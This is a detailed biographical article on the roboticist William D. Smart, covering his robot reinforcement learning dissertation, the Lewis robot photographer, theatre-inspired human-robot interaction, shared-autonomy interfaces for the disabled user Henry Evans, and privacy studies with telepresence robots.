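# The career of the roboticist William D. Smart

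## Education, academic posts and the doctoral work on robot learning

William D. Smart, who goes by Bill, is a Scottish-born roboticist and a professor at Oregon State University in Corvallis. He works on mobile robots, which use their own sensors to move through their surroundings, and on human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots perceive, understand and work with each other. He began his career with a doctorate on robots that learn from reward. He later worked on a robot that photographed guests at receptions and on interfaces that let disabled people direct a robot, and he wrote about robots and the law. Much of his engineering work addresses the difficulty that a person can know what a robot should do but be unable to express it in terms of motor speeds and sensor readings.

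Smart earned a first-class BSc in computer science at the University of Dundee in 1991 and an MSc at the University of Edinburgh, specialising in intelligent robotics, in 1992. He then spent a year and a half at Dundee as a research assistant working on intelligent user interfaces, and held short visiting posts at Trinity College Dublin and the University of Coimbra in Portugal. According to the vita in his dissertation, *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2002), he moved to Brown University in the United States in 1994 and received a master's degree there in 1996 and a doctorate in 2002. By then he had a post at Washington University in St. Louis. He spent a 15-month sabbatical in 2010–11 at Willow Garage, a robotics company in Menlo Park, California, and joined Oregon State University as an associate professor in 2012. The university's staff page, *Bill Smart*, now lists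 him as professor and as associate director for academics of its Collaborative Robotics and Intelligent Systems Institute.

Oregon State University's *Our History* gives the length of Smart's time in St. Louis as 11 years, while the speaker biography in the university's colloquium notice *Shared Autonomy Systems for a Robot Personal Assistant* gives 12. Eleven is probably the better figure. In a lab history hosted by Oregon State, Cindy Grimm, a computer scientist who taught at both universities, writes that she arrived in St. Louis in the fall of 2000 and that Smart came a semester later, before finishing his doctorate, which puts his start in early 2001.

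Leslie Pack Kaelbling, a specialist in reinforcement learning, supervised Smart's dissertation. It starts from the familiar complaint that robot control code fills up with "magic numbers" that the programmer must set by hand for each new environment. Smart wanted the programmer to specify the task and the robot to work out the details. He considered learning worthwhile only if it outperformed what a reasonably experienced programmer could write in about the same time, or matched it in less.

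### Q-learning and the missing reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that lead to more numerical reward. At each time step the robot is in some state, such as a position and heading in a corridor. It takes an action, such as turning left at a certain speed, then enters a new state and receives a reward, which may well be zero. The robot has to learn a policy, the rule that determines which action it takes in each state.

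Smart built on a method called Q-learning. It keeps a number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state s and action a. The number estimates how much reward the robot will collect in the long run if it takes that action there and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step the program revises the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the "max" is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

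*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, by Smart and Kaelbling, uses a corridor task in which the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the far end and nothing otherwise. The authors set α to 0.2 and γ to 0.99. Suppose every value estimate starts at 0. On the first run, only the value of the last step changes, rising to 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the robot follows the same route again, the step before the last now leads to a state worth 2, so its own value rises to 0.2 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.396. On a third run, the value of the step before that rises to about 0.078. The reward's effect moves back one step per run, so the starting point of a 70-step route has no value until the 70th run.

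That is the good case, because the robot reached the end. If it never does, every reward and every next state's value is zero, so the updates leave all the values at zero. The robot then has no basis for choosing one action over another, so it moves at random until it finds the reward, which it is unlikely to do by chance.

A denser reward, such as one that rewarded the robot at every step for keeping away from the walls, would have avoided this trouble by giving it something to learn from immediately. Smart acknowledges this and calls the corridor reward a very poor one for the task. He chose it partly as a stress test. His better reason is that sparse rewards are far easier for people to write down, because they correspond to events such as arriving or crashing, whereas the designer of a dense reward has to think about what it does in every part of the space.

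The rest of the dissertation depends on the fact that Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, whatever action the robot actually takes next. In principle, the method can therefore learn a good policy from experience gathered while someone else drove the robot badly. Related methods such as SARSA lack this property because they learn the value of the policy in use at the time.

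### HEDGER: estimating values between experiences

Textbook Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, but a robot's sensor readings do not fit in one. Smart gives the example of a robot with 24 sonar sensors. Even if the programmer reduces each reading to "close" or "far", there are 2²⁴ possible states, almost 17 million. A robot whose state changed 50 times a second would experience 180,000 state-action pairs in an hour, and a real robot changes state much more slowly.

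HEDGER, the algorithm at the centre of the dissertation, replaces the table with a memory of past experiences. To estimate the value of an action in a given state, it combines the state and action into a single point and finds the nearest stored points, each with its current value. It gives each neighbour a weight of e^(−(d/h)²), where d is the distance to the neighbour and h, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then fits a flat surface to the weighted neighbours and takes the surface's height at the new point as the estimate. Statisticians call this locally weighted regression. It produces usable estimates from very few points, which matters when a robot has to move to collect each one. It also keeps old experience intact, whereas neural networks at the time tended to lose what they had learned about one region while training on another.

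Extrapolation is dangerous because a surface fitted to the data keeps sloping beyond it and can soon reach absurd values. In ordinary statistics that ruins one prediction, but in Q-learning the bad estimate enters the next update through the "max" term, and the error spreads until the whole set of values is worthless.

So HEDGER uses a regression only if the query has enough neighbours and lies inside an ellipsoid drawn around them. The answer must also lie between the lowest and highest values that the rewards so far could produce. The upper limit is the largest reward divided by (1 − γ), which is the total from collecting that reward at every step forever. (In the corridor this is 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, which is very loose, because the robot collects its 10 only once and no true value can exceed 10.) If any check fails, HEDGER instead uses a weighted average of stored values. An average always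 lies within the range of its inputs, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Gordon had shown that approximators that average in this way are safe to use in place of the table.

Smart tested these components on mountain-car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gather speed for another. The ellipsoid check and the limits on values, tested together, clearly improved performance on every measure, as did a rule that pulls neighbouring values toward each new one. Falling back to an average instead of a fixed default value made no statistically significant difference, but Smart kept the feature because he reasoned that a badly chosen default could do real damage elsewhere.

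He also compared HEDGER with an otherwise identical system that used only averaging. After 500 training runs, HEDGER got the car up the hill in 95.33% of tests and the averaging system in 92.60%, a difference within the margin of error. HEDGER's advantage was that it learned faster, coming close to its final level after roughly ten runs in control of the car. That speed hardly matters in a simulation, but it is important for a robot that has to drive every run in real time.

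There was no proof that the method would always settle on good values, and Smart could name cases where the ellipsoid fails. For instance, if the stored points form a C shape, the ellipsoid also includes the empty space in the middle, where the robot has no experience.

### JAQL: letting someone else drive first

HEDGER does nothing about the missing reward. For that Smart built JAQL, a framework that wraps around HEDGER and splits learning into two phases.

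In the first phase, a simple program or a person with a joystick controls the robot while the learning software records each state, action and reward and performs the usual Q-learning updates on this record. The driver keeps the robot safe and takes it to the places where rewards are. In the second phase, the learned policy controls the robot, with occasional random variations so that it keeps trying new actions. If the original driver was a program, it can keep running in the background and supply an action when HEDGER has too little data.

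JAQL uses the driving as experience of which actions lead where, and Q-learning works out from it which actions are best. It does not try to imitate the driver. A system that faithfully imitated a bad driver would drive badly, but bad driving can even help JAQL. When Smart used a steering program as the driver, between runs he changed how sharply it corrected its steering, because a program that always responds to the same angle with the same turn gives the learner nothing to compare.

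JAQL also speeds up the slow spread of reward to earlier steps. It stores the steps of a run and, when a reward arrives, updates them in reverse order. With the corridor numbers, this produces the values 2, 0.396 and 0.078 after one run, whereas updating in forward order takes three. The values still shrink about fivefold with each step back and are under a millionth ten steps before the last, so the robot still needs repeated runs.

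The weak spot in the design is the handover. In practice a person decided when to switch, though ideally the software would determine when its estimates were good enough to drive on. The estimates can't be checked against the true Q-values, which nobody knows, and agreement with the driver proves little when the driver may be poor.

### The experiments on a real robot

Smart and Kaelbling tried the system on a B21r, a cylindrical research robot on four wheels with a laser rangefinder that measured distances across the half-circle in front of it. In the corridor task, a fixed rule set the forward speed, faster in the middle and slower near the walls, and the learner controlled only the rate of turn. Software that Smart had written converted the laser readings into three inputs for the learner: the distance to the end of the corridor, the robot's position across it, and its angle to a point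 20 metres ahead on the centre line.

A steering program that Smart had written in a few minutes drove the first 30 runs, taking 110 steps on average to reach the end and 92 at best. After those runs, the learned policy did significantly better in tests than its best training example, which is good evidence that JAQL was not merely copying. Performance dropped just after the learned policy took over, as the robot began to meet situations that the steering program had never got it into, and then recovered. After 35 runs under its own control, the robot's average was statistically indistinguishable from the 72 steps that one of the authors achieved with a joystick while trying to drive as well as possible. Each evaluation used at most ten starting positions, so the tests could have missed a real difference between the two, but the improvement from 110 steps is large.

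In a longer corridor, a person provided the examples by driving the robot, sloppily on purpose. The examples averaged 189 steps, when about 105 was the best possible. Ten of these runs were enough for the first phase, and the robot's final performance again matched careful joystick driving. Smart and Kaelbling attributed the difference to variety, since a person weaving about exposes the learner to more of the space than a tidy program does. Training took about two hours in each corridor.

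Obstacle avoidance was harder. The robot drove at a constant speed toward a target about three metres away, with one obstacle in between, and again learned only to steer. It earned 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. Corridor walls keep a robot roughly on course, but in open space a policy that is almost right can miss the target and never get back to it. The learned policy never reached the target until it had been trained on 15 joystick examples, and then it succeeded in only two of ten tests. The robot soon learned to swerve, because the penalty for hitting the obstacle was close by and its effect spread quickly. The reward was further away, and until its value had spread back far enough, the robot would swerve and then head in the wrong direction. With more training it reached the target from all the test positions, again after about two hours in total.

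To measure how much the examples helped, the authors simulated the same task without them. They made the task easier by removing the obstacle and pointing the robot straight at the target. The simulated robot turned at random until it received its first reward, with a limit of one week of simulated time.

| Starting distance | Runs that reached the target | Average time of those runs |
|---|---|---|
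| 1 m | 46.2% | 2.03 hours |
| 2 m | 25.0% | 6.24 hours |
| 3 m | 18.7% | 6.54 hours |

The real robot's batteries lasted six hours at most, so even the average successful run from three metres would have outlasted them. The averages also make the random robot look better than it was, because they leave out every run that failed. If each failure is counted as the full week, an attempt to find the reward just once from three metres took nearly 138 hours on average. The exact percentages depend on how the random turns are drawn. With a different distribution, Smart got 28.6% from three metres. A cleverer way of exploring would presumably do better than either, as the authors acknowledge. But the gap is so wide that it seems safe to conclude that, with rewards this sparse, a robot of this kind needed someone to show it where they were.

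The claim about programmers is much weaker. Smart and Kaelbling conclude that their system learns good policies faster than "moderately experienced programmers" can write them. Their evidence is anecdotal and concerns novices, who in their experience could take up to a week to write a good wall-following program. The two hours of training also exclude the work of writing the software that turned laser readings into useful quantities, which is the kind of hand-crafting that learning was meant to reduce. These gaps left the case promising but unproven by the standard Smart had set himself.

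Both tasks were also simple, and in each the robot learned only how fast to turn. When Smart added a second obstacle, the space of states and actions grew from five dimensions to seven, and the robot never found the target despite extended training. He suspected that a space of that size needs more examples than a person can reasonably supply, and that straight-line distance, which HEDGER uses to pick neighbours, becomes a poor guide to which experiences are alike.

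This early work used a robot with an 800 MHz processor. Today, robots that learn from demonstrations mostly use large neural networks, which researchers train on many hours of recorded human operation. These robots usually start by copying the operator's actions, which Smart set out to avoid, though developers often add learning from reward afterwards. Smart has stayed with the subject. The Personal Robotics Group at Oregon State University, where he works with his students, lists learning from demonstration among its research areas, along with privacy and the sharing of control between person and robot.

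## The robot photographer and the study of how people read robots

In 2001 Cindy Grimm, Smart's colleague at Washington University, suggested building a robot that took photographs. The two wanted a project that would bring undergraduates into robotics, and students wrote the code. "With a lot of robot stuff, it's difficult to get people enthusiastic," Smart told Fredrix (2002) for the Associated Press story *Robotic photographer will roam wedding to take candid shots*, which put the cost at $50,000 to $70,000.

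They called the robot Lewis, after the explorer Meriwether Lewis. It was a B21r, the model that Smart had trained to drive down corridors. It was a bright red cylinder about four feet tall, weighing 300 pounds, with its camera at the eye level of a short adult. An earlier robot, Minerva, had given tours of a Smithsonian museum, where it was meant to be the centre of attention. Grimm and Smart (2002), in *Lewis the Robotic Photographer*, instead wanted Lewis to move through a crowd taking pictures, ideally without anyone noticing it.

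### From a patch of skin to a picture

Lewis's software first marked each pixel of the video image as skin or not skin. It used colour and ignored brightness, because skin of every tone falls in much the same reddish range and differs mainly in brightness. The team did not report how often Lewis missed people of different skin tones. Some faces lay close to the edge of the range, and Dixon, Grimm and Smart (2003) note in *Picture Composition for a Robot Photographer* that the software could detect such a face in one frame and lose it in the next. The colour of the lighting also affected detection, so at every new venue the team had to mark the skin by hand in five to ten sample images.

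Plenty of things in a ballroom are the colour of skin. To weed them out, the software grouped neighbouring skin pixels into patches, dropped those with the wrong proportions for a face, and worked out how high each remaining patch was above the floor. The laser rangefinder scanned about a foot off the ground, where it would normally hit the legs of whoever the face belonged to, and so gave the distance to the person. The height then follows from trigonometry:

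height of patch = height of camera + D × tan θ

Here D is the horizontal distance from the camera and θ is the angle of the patch above the camera's level. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the floor and a person stands 2 m away. A patch 5 degrees above the camera is 2 × tan 5° = 0.175 m higher than it, or about 1.675 m from the floor. The software accepted heights between four and seven feet (1.22 to 2.13 m), so it would keep this patch. A patch at 25 degrees would be about 2.43 m from the floor, and the software would reject it as too high for a face. The software also used the distance to check that the patch was the right size.

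The test fails when the laser hits something unrelated to the patch. Suppose a face on a poster 6 m away is 10 degrees above the camera, which puts it 2.56 m up. If a chair stands 2 m away in the same direction, the software uses the chair's distance, calculates a height of 1.85 m and accepts the poster as a person. Lewis did photograph posters and pink flowers. The team tolerated this because they preferred a few pictures of flowers to missing a guest.

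Next the robot had to choose where to stand. The software divided the floor into 20 cm squares and scored each one as a place to take a picture. Byers, Dixon and colleagues (2003), in *Say Cheese!*, suggest adding e^(−(d − 5.5)²) to a square's score for each person, where d is that person's distance in feet. A square 5.5 feet from someone gets 1 point, while one at four or seven feet gets about 0.1. Other rules lowered the score where one person would hide another, or where the camera would be equally far from two people, since a pair in conversation would then both appear in profile. Distant squares and squares behind obstacles also lost points. The robot then drove to the highest-scoring square.

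This planning was nearly useless in a crowd because Lewis spent so long steering around people that its subjects had usually moved by the time it arrived. Wandering at random worked better because, in a full room, there was somebody to photograph from almost anywhere.

Once the robot was in position, the software started with the face nearest the centre of the image and worked out an ideal border around it. If the border cut through another face, the software included that person and worked out a new border. In *An Autonomous Robot Photographer*, Byers, Dixon and colleagues took the rules from ordinary photography: put faces about a third of the way down the picture, keep a lone subject slightly off centre, fill the middle of the frame and leave nobody crossing the edge. The camera then turned and zoomed toward that framing.

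This took about five seconds, long enough for people to turn away. Sometimes the camera also swung back and forth around the ideal framing without settling on it. The solution was to have Lewis accept worse framing the longer it tried, until eventually it took the picture anyway. Later robot photographers need fewer hand-written rules. Digital Camera World's *This AI robot photographer can read your mind* describes PhotoBot, a 2024 system that uses a language model to find a reference photograph that suits the user's request.

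### Three events and two measures of quality

Lewis was first used in public in July 2002 at SIGGRAPH, a major computer graphics conference, in San Antonio. In October it worked at a hotel reception for science writers in St. Louis, and later at the wedding reception of a member of the department's support staff. Visitors could look through the pictures at a nearby computer and print or email the ones they liked.

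| Event | Running time | People present | Pictures taken | Printed or emailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGGRAPH | over 40 hours in five days | over 5,000 | 3,008 | 1,053 (35%) |
| Science writers' reception | 2 hours | about 150 | 220 | 11 (5%) |
| Wedding reception | just over 2 hours | 70 | 82 | 2 (2%) |

*(Not) Interacting with a Robot Photographer*, by Smart, Grimm and colleagues, gives the figure for the science writers as 5% in the text and 11% in a table. Eleven pictures out of 220 is 5%, so someone probably copied the number of pictures into a column of percentages. Neither figure fits well with *Robotic photographer perfect for many occasions*, a Washington University in St. Louis news release, which reports that many of the science writers took prints home.

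The share of Lewis's pictures that people wanted seems to have depended more on the setting than on the quality of the pictures. At SIGGRAPH, where Lewis was the exhibit, the share was 35%, which Byers and colleagues took as a sign of quality and thought compared well with what an average person achieves. Lewis was a sideshow at the receptions, and at the one for science writers the share was a seventh of what it had been at SIGGRAPH, even though the robot had by then switched from low-resolution video to a proper digital still camera. Smart and colleagues also say that people asked for more pictures where the robot was the main attraction, and that technically minded people seemed more interested in them.

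The team also asked people with no connection to the project to rate more than 2,000 randomly chosen photographs. The raters judged 9% very good, 20% good, 28% neutral, 25% bad and 18% very bad, so 29% were good or better and 43% were bad or worse. Byers and colleagues describe the 29% as roughly a third and add that professionals also throw away many of their pictures. The same raters had not yet judged an amateur's snapshots, but the team planned to mix human photographs in with the robot's without telling the raters which were which. Without that comparison, the ratings show that Lewis often took a decent picture, but not how its pictures compared with those of a guest with a camera.

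David Laidlaw, a computer scientist at Brown University and a photographer, told the Associated Press that Lewis's pictures were generally below average and that some cut off people's heads. He also made allowance for the fact that Lewis showed every picture it took.

The robot's worst practical problem was lighting. The team spent three evenings at the hotel before the science writers' reception, mostly adjusting the face-finder to the room. At the wedding, Lewis did well while guests queued at the buffet, but the team had to recalibrate it when the hosts lowered the lights. When the hosts lowered them again for dancing, the face-finder stopped working. The rapper Nelly's staff once asked for Lewis at a birthday party, but Smart turned them down because there was too little time to prepare the robot for the venue.

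### A person, a pet or an appliance

Lewis began as a way to get students interested in navigation and vision. After watching guests with it, the team became much more interested in how people behave around a robot. As Smart and colleagues acknowledge, most of their evidence is anecdotal. They recorded impressions and did not count behaviours, and the three events differed in lighting, setting and audience. Students were also there to explain the robot, which must have affected how people saw it.

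The researchers observed that some people tried to engage Lewis as they would a person, by waving, speaking to it, or standing in front of it and smiling. Lewis had no software for recognising any of this. Some of them gave up quickly, while others persisted with baby talk, using slow, simple words and matching gestures. Those who persisted seemed to end up more confused than those who had walked off. Once people believed that the robot was intelligent, they were willing to treat it as a slow human or a pet.

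The rest treated Lewis as a household appliance and ignored it. This surprised the team, since the robot was large and bright red, and many of the wedding guests had never seen a mobile robot. Smart and colleagues suspected that its slow, smooth movement and lack of human signals made it easy to disregard. Being ignored helped Lewis take candid photographs. At SIGGRAPH, where people watched the robot closely, most pictures were frontal and half-posed, and Lewis had the best chance of a natural shot when a student was distracting the subject with an explanation.

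A programming shortcoming produced one of Lewis's most engaging behaviours. The camera swept across the room while the software looked for faces, but the software was so slow that by the time it found one, the camera had moved past and had to swing back. Onlookers saw this as a double take, and it made the robot seem intelligent. Similarly, when a stray sensor reading made Lewis pause or turn toward someone who was waving, people appeared to think the robot had seen them but was busy, and most preferred that to being ignored. Smart and colleagues concluded that a robot may not need to understand a wave. If it looked toward the movement or stopped for a second, people would probably find it easier to deal with.

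People who were paying attention also wanted to know what Lewis was doing. At SIGGRAPH it played a shutter sound with each picture, but the hall was too noisy for most people to hear it. For the science writers, the team added a flash that went off just after the picture, only as a signal. People posing liked the flash, but people in conversation did not. Visitors most often suggested that the robot say "cheese" or give some other warning. Grimm and Smart had promised that in their description of the SIGGRAPH exhibit, but the team ran short of time and fielded a much simpler system than planned.

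At SIGGRAPH, Lewis had to find a glowing orange lamp hanging from the ceiling to check its position, and it could not take pictures until it had done so. People hoping for a portrait sometimes stood in front of it and blocked its view of the lamp, so it kept looking. To them it seemed to be staring at the ceiling, and some called out or waved to help. The team considered having Lewis explain itself aloud, but they expected curious guests to respond by blocking the lamp on purpose. Another idea was to make the robot appear to be doing something people would find more natural. This proposal contrasts with Smart's later legal writing, which warns against the "android fallacy" of treating robots as if they were people.

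### What actors know about movement

David Lu, a doctoral student whose examination committee Smart co-chaired, studied why people misread robots in this way. His *Contextualized Robot Navigation* (2014) starts from theory of mind, the belief that something has goals and perceptions of its own, which lets people predict what it will do. People need very little of this to predict a vending machine, which reacts to coins and buttons, and a great deal to predict each other. Robots fall somewhere in between, but because they move through the physical world, people tend to start with the human model, which the robot then fails to match. A robot may cross a building efficiently without touching anything and still look stupid because it got in someone's way or didn't respond to a wave.

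Actors face a related problem. Lu told Tokar, in *Futurama Drama*, that an actor can't become Hamlet but can make each action look consistent with being Hamlet. A roboticist can't give a machine an inner life either, but can choose movements that let an audience see a purpose in its actions. Theatre also provides controlled scenes for testing those movements. Lu and Smart developed the idea in a 2011 paper that treated human-robot interaction as theatre.

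Their partner was Annamaria Pileggi, an actor and director who taught acting and stage movement at Washington University. They put a robot into a stage movement class as an acting partner. The work drew on Viewpoints, a method of actor training that breaks movement down into elements such as tempo, distance and response to other performers. A robot on wheels can vary these even if it has no face. The group also composed a piece called *Forgiveness*, with a written score of movements, and performed it with human actors and a robot.

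In March 2010 Smart and Pileggi organised a workshop at the HRI conference in Osaka with Leila Takayama, a Willow Garage researcher who was working with animators and sound designers to make robots easier to read. The programme of *What do collaborations with the arts have to say about HRI?* (2010) included talks on a miniature robot musical and on a production of *A Midsummer Night's Dream* with flying robots. The organisers acknowledged that researchers and artists can struggle to agree on whether a collaboration has succeeded, because researchers in human-robot interaction expect rigorous measurements and artists often judge their work in other ways.

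Lu did take measurements, but of something narrower than acting. Many robots plan their routes with a costmap, a grid in which each square carries a penalty for driving through it, and take the path with the lowest total. An ordinary costmap penalizes going near walls. Lu added a penalty for going near a person, so that the robot would leave people more room. This penalty needs careful tuning, because if it is too small compared with the penalty for extra distance, the route with the lowest total still runs straight past the person.

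The user study was in an office corridor 17 metres long and about 1.5 metres wide. Participants walked from one room to another while a robot travelled along the same corridor, and Lu compared their walking speeds under different robot behaviours. The system used new costmaps and also controlled the robot's gaze. Lu reports that the altered costmaps had a significant effect on the interaction. This is better evidence than anything from the Lewis events, but it supports the costmaps more than the theatre work, because an engineer might have thought of giving people more room without any contact with actors.

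The collaboration with Pileggi lasted six years and led to a full play, Liza Birkenmeier's *Sky Sky Sky*, which opened in spring 2015. Pileggi directed it, and Lu was chief robot programmer. The play is set in 2061 and follows Joan, an older woman who needs a robot caregiver after a heart attack. A PR2, a two-armed wheeled research robot built by Willow Garage, played the caregiver. Lu thought an audience reacts differently to an actual machine on stage, with its plastic body and whirring fans, than to an actor playing one.

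## Willow Garage and Oregon State: robots that share control with a person

The PR2 that played Joan's caregiver came from Willow Garage. Scott Hassan, a key software developer at Google, had started the company in 2006 to make autonomous personal robots. The PR2 weighed 500 pounds and stood four feet four inches tall, with a spine that could raise it another foot. WGBH's *You Know You Want One* (2012) valued it at $400,000 and reported that the company had given 11 to research institutions. Robohub's *Willow Garage changes direction* (2013) counted about 50 worldwide. Hassan eventually closed the company. In IEEE Spectrum's *Scott Hassan on Willow Garage and the Future of Suitable Technologies*, he said that he had been "a little bit optimistic" about how hard the job would be, and that the biggest problem was finding a market.

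Smart spent his 2010–11 sabbatical at Willow Garage, writing software for the PR2. In *Shared Autonomy Interfaces for Mobile Manipulation Robots*, a talk at Oregon State on 2 May 2011, he argued for a less ambitious kind of robot. A fully autonomous robot needs good solutions to perception, planning and several other hard problems before it can do useful work in a real building. A robot that can ask a person for help when it is unsure can be useful much sooner. In this arrangement, called shared autonomy, the robot does some parts of a task alone and a person does the parts the robot does badly.

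A hypothetical example shows why this could help so much. Suppose fetching a cup takes five steps, and the robot succeeds at each of four steps 98% of the time but finds the right cup only 60% of the time. If failures are independent, it completes the task about 55% of the time (0.98⁴ × 0.6). If a person always points out the right cup, the figure rises to 92%. But the robot has to know when it is unsure, because one that is confidently wrong won't ask for help. The person also needs some way to answer, and most robot controls are designed for people who can use both hands.

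In Smart's dissertation, a person drove the robot only until it could take over, whereas in shared autonomy the person remains part of the system.

### Henry Evans and the PR2

A brainstem stroke left Henry Evans quadriplegic and unable to speak. After long therapy he could move his head and a finger, which was enough to use a computer. In October 2010 he saw Charlie Kemp, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, demonstrate a PR2 on television and immediately imagined using one as a substitute for his own body. He contacted the researchers and named the resulting project Robots for Humanity. Its partners were Kemp's laboratory, Willow Garage and Smart's laboratory. The paper *Robots for Humanity* (Chen, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2013) describes four workshops between March 2011 and February 2012, where Evans and his wife Jane, his main caregiver, helped design and test the tools.

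*Mobile Manipulation Through An Assistive Home Robot*, by Ciocarlie, Hsiao and colleagues, describes the main interface. Evans moved a cursor with a head tracker and clicked with his thumb. His screen showed the view from the robot's camera and a 3D picture of its surroundings, and he could choose how much to leave to the robot. At the lowest level of autonomy, he dragged arrows and rings to move the gripper in one direction at a time. He could also place a virtual gripper where he wanted the robot to take hold, and it turned green if the software could find a collision-free path there. In simple scenes, he could click on an object and leave the whole grasp to the robot.

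The team compared the first two methods on a shelf so crowded that the robot could not pick out objects by itself. In three ten-minute runs with the virtual gripper, Evans retrieved five, three and two objects without a collision. In two runs where he dragged the gripper all the way, he retrieved one object with one collision, then two objects with two collisions. Five runs by one person are too few to show how big the advantage is, but it makes sense that a path planner would do better than a person steering the arm around obstacles one direction at a time.

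Evans also used the robot at a shopping mall, where he gave Halloween candy to more than a dozen children in an hour. The hardest test was at home, where he had the robot fetch a towel from the kitchen. It succeeded on the first attempt, in 54 minutes.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Drive from the living room to the kitchen | 21 |
| Open a cabinet to look inside | 6 |
| Close the cabinet | 11 |
| Open a drawer | 6 |
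| Grasp the towel | 3 |
| Bring the towel to Evans | 7 |

Driving took more than half the time because a timing fault between the laser and the robot's computers made most attempts at automatic navigation fail, so Evans had to steer. Nobody had written a program for closing a cabinet, so he pushed the door shut with the robot's forearm. Direct control let him work around both problems, but it was slow. In another test at the house, the robot's fan blew the curtains around, and the navigation software treated them as obstacles.

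Willow Garage did most of the work on this interface. Smart is not an author of the paper about it, though Ciocarlie and colleagues credit his laboratory as a partner in the wider project. He is a co-author of the *Robots for Humanity* article, as is Daniel Lazewatsky, a researcher in his group. In a later talk at Oregon State University, Smart emphasized letting Evans direct the robot without a laptop or monitor.

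### Pointing with the head

In *Context-sensitive in-the-world interfaces for mobile manipulation robots* (2012), Lazewatsky and Smart let a person use only head movements and one button to direct a PR2 to pick up and move objects on a table.

First, the system estimates the head's pose, meaning its position and the direction it faces. The version that the team tried with Evans did this with a Kinect, a cheap camera that also measures depth. Next, the software projects a line straight out from the face into the robot's 3D model of its surroundings. Each point on the line has the form

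x = p + t n

where p is the position of the head, n is the direction it faces and t is the distance along the line. The software looks for the smallest positive t at which the line meets a surface in the model, and takes whatever is there as the user's choice. The user confirms it with the button, and the robot works out how to move its arm. For this to work, the head position and the model must use the same coordinates, so the system has to know where the head-tracking camera is relative to the robot.

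A small error in the angle can move the spot a long way on a table. Suppose the user's head is 0.5 m above the tabletop and points at a spot 1.5 m away on it. An error of 3 degrees to the side moves the spot by about 8 cm, but an error of 3 degrees upward moves it 31 cm farther away, because the line meets the table at a shallow angle.

Averaging recent readings makes the pointer steadier but slower to respond. With 30 readings a second, averaging the last 15 would cut random error roughly fourfold, if the errors are independent, and make the pointer lag by about a quarter of a second. In the tests, Evans needed a quick response for large head movements and a steady pointer for settling on an object, so no single setting suited both. He also needed to know where the system estimated he was pointing. The team fixed a laser pointer to the robot's head to show him, but regarded this as a stopgap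 unless he could control when the laser was on.

Lazewatsky and Smart describe their evaluations as preliminary and conclude that the interface is intuitive and effective. They also demonstrated it on a sorting task, in which the user directed the PR2 to put objects into "trash" and "recycle" piles. This task requires little precision in placing objects, since a pile is a large target. Choosing objects by pointing is generally harder than it sounds. *Intuitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites success rates of only 51% to 69% for a 2013 system that followed pointing arms, and treats flexible selection with a single depth camera in changing scenes as an open problem.

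In *Accessible interfaces for robot assistants*, Lazewatsky and Smart (2014) removed the screen in another way, by projecting the controls onto surfaces and objects so that a user could assign the robot a task at the place where it was to be done. In *Evaluation of Interfaces for 3d Pointing*, Lazewatsky and Smart (2015) compared Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, with depth-camera tracking as ways of pointing with the head.

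Another project at Oregon State University applied shared autonomy to household appliances, whose knobs, switches and buttons are hard for robots to find. A person shows the robot where a control is, and the robot turns or presses it. The robot saves the location in a map of the appliance, so the person has to show it only once. In pilot studies, this method was faster, less frustrating and more often successful than having the person steer the robot by clicking and dragging. The university gives no date, participant numbers or success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The map fails if someone bumps the appliance, so the group planned to have the robot locate each appliance again every time the robot returned to it.

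Evans is still testing robots, now with other researchers. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), he controls a mobile robot with a head-worn sensor. Carnegie Mellon University's *SCS Researchers Learn Much From In-Home Test of Adaptive Robot Interface* describes a week in which he used Stretch, a commercial one-armed robot, at home. Each day he had it move a blanket off him, wipe his face with a tissue and throw the tissue away. So suitable robots are now on the market, but much of the work on controlling them is still at the trial stage. For example, in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) ran "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person does the job of part of the system.

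### Privacy and the person behind the robot

A robot that acts as one person's body in a home also carries a camera around the other people who live there. Smart studied this with Cindy Grimm, the roboticist Matthew Rueben and the psychologist Frank Bernieri.

They began by asking what people could mean by privacy. *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (Rueben, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) divides it into control over information, physical space, thoughts and social contact, and then subdivides each. The goal is something an experimenter can measure. Whether a robot threatens privacy is too vague a question, but researchers can ask whether someone alone in a room with a staring PR2 would feel comfortable changing a shirt.

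One way to protect privacy is to blur private objects in the robot's video. Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Physical Marker Interfaces for Protecting Visual Privacy from Mobile Robots*, compared three ways of telling a robot janitor which objects in an office to blur: clicking on them on a screen, placing physical markers on them, and pointing at them with a wand. The screen was quicker and easier to use, though people who used markers remembered better what they had tagged. Smart favored interfaces without screens mainly because some people can't easily use a computer. The result doesn't undermine that argument, but it suggests that people who can use a screen may be better off with one.

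The group's most informative privacy experiments changed only what people believed about the robot's operator. Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2019), in *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, ran four online studies with animated videos of a PR2. In the first, 64 people watched the robot open a refrigerator, look inside and close the door. Some had read that their sister was operating the robot to see their remodelled kitchen, and the others that a home appraiser they had never met was using it to check the kitchen. The people who imagined their sister operating it were more comfortable by 0.85 standard deviations, a large difference for identical footage. Many in the other group called the appraiser "nosy".

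In the fourth study, 65 people imagined a guest attending their party through the robot. The guest was either a close friend or someone they had met that day. In the videos, the robot made eye contact, looked in a desk drawer, picked up a family photograph and entered a messy bedroom. Every composite measure of concern was higher for the stranger. Looking in the drawer was the most worrying act for 45 of the 65.

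Trust in the operator accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in any of these measures, so something else must also have affected them. People's general attitudes toward telepresence robots mattered less consistently, accounting for half the variation in their responses in the third study but much less in the fourth.

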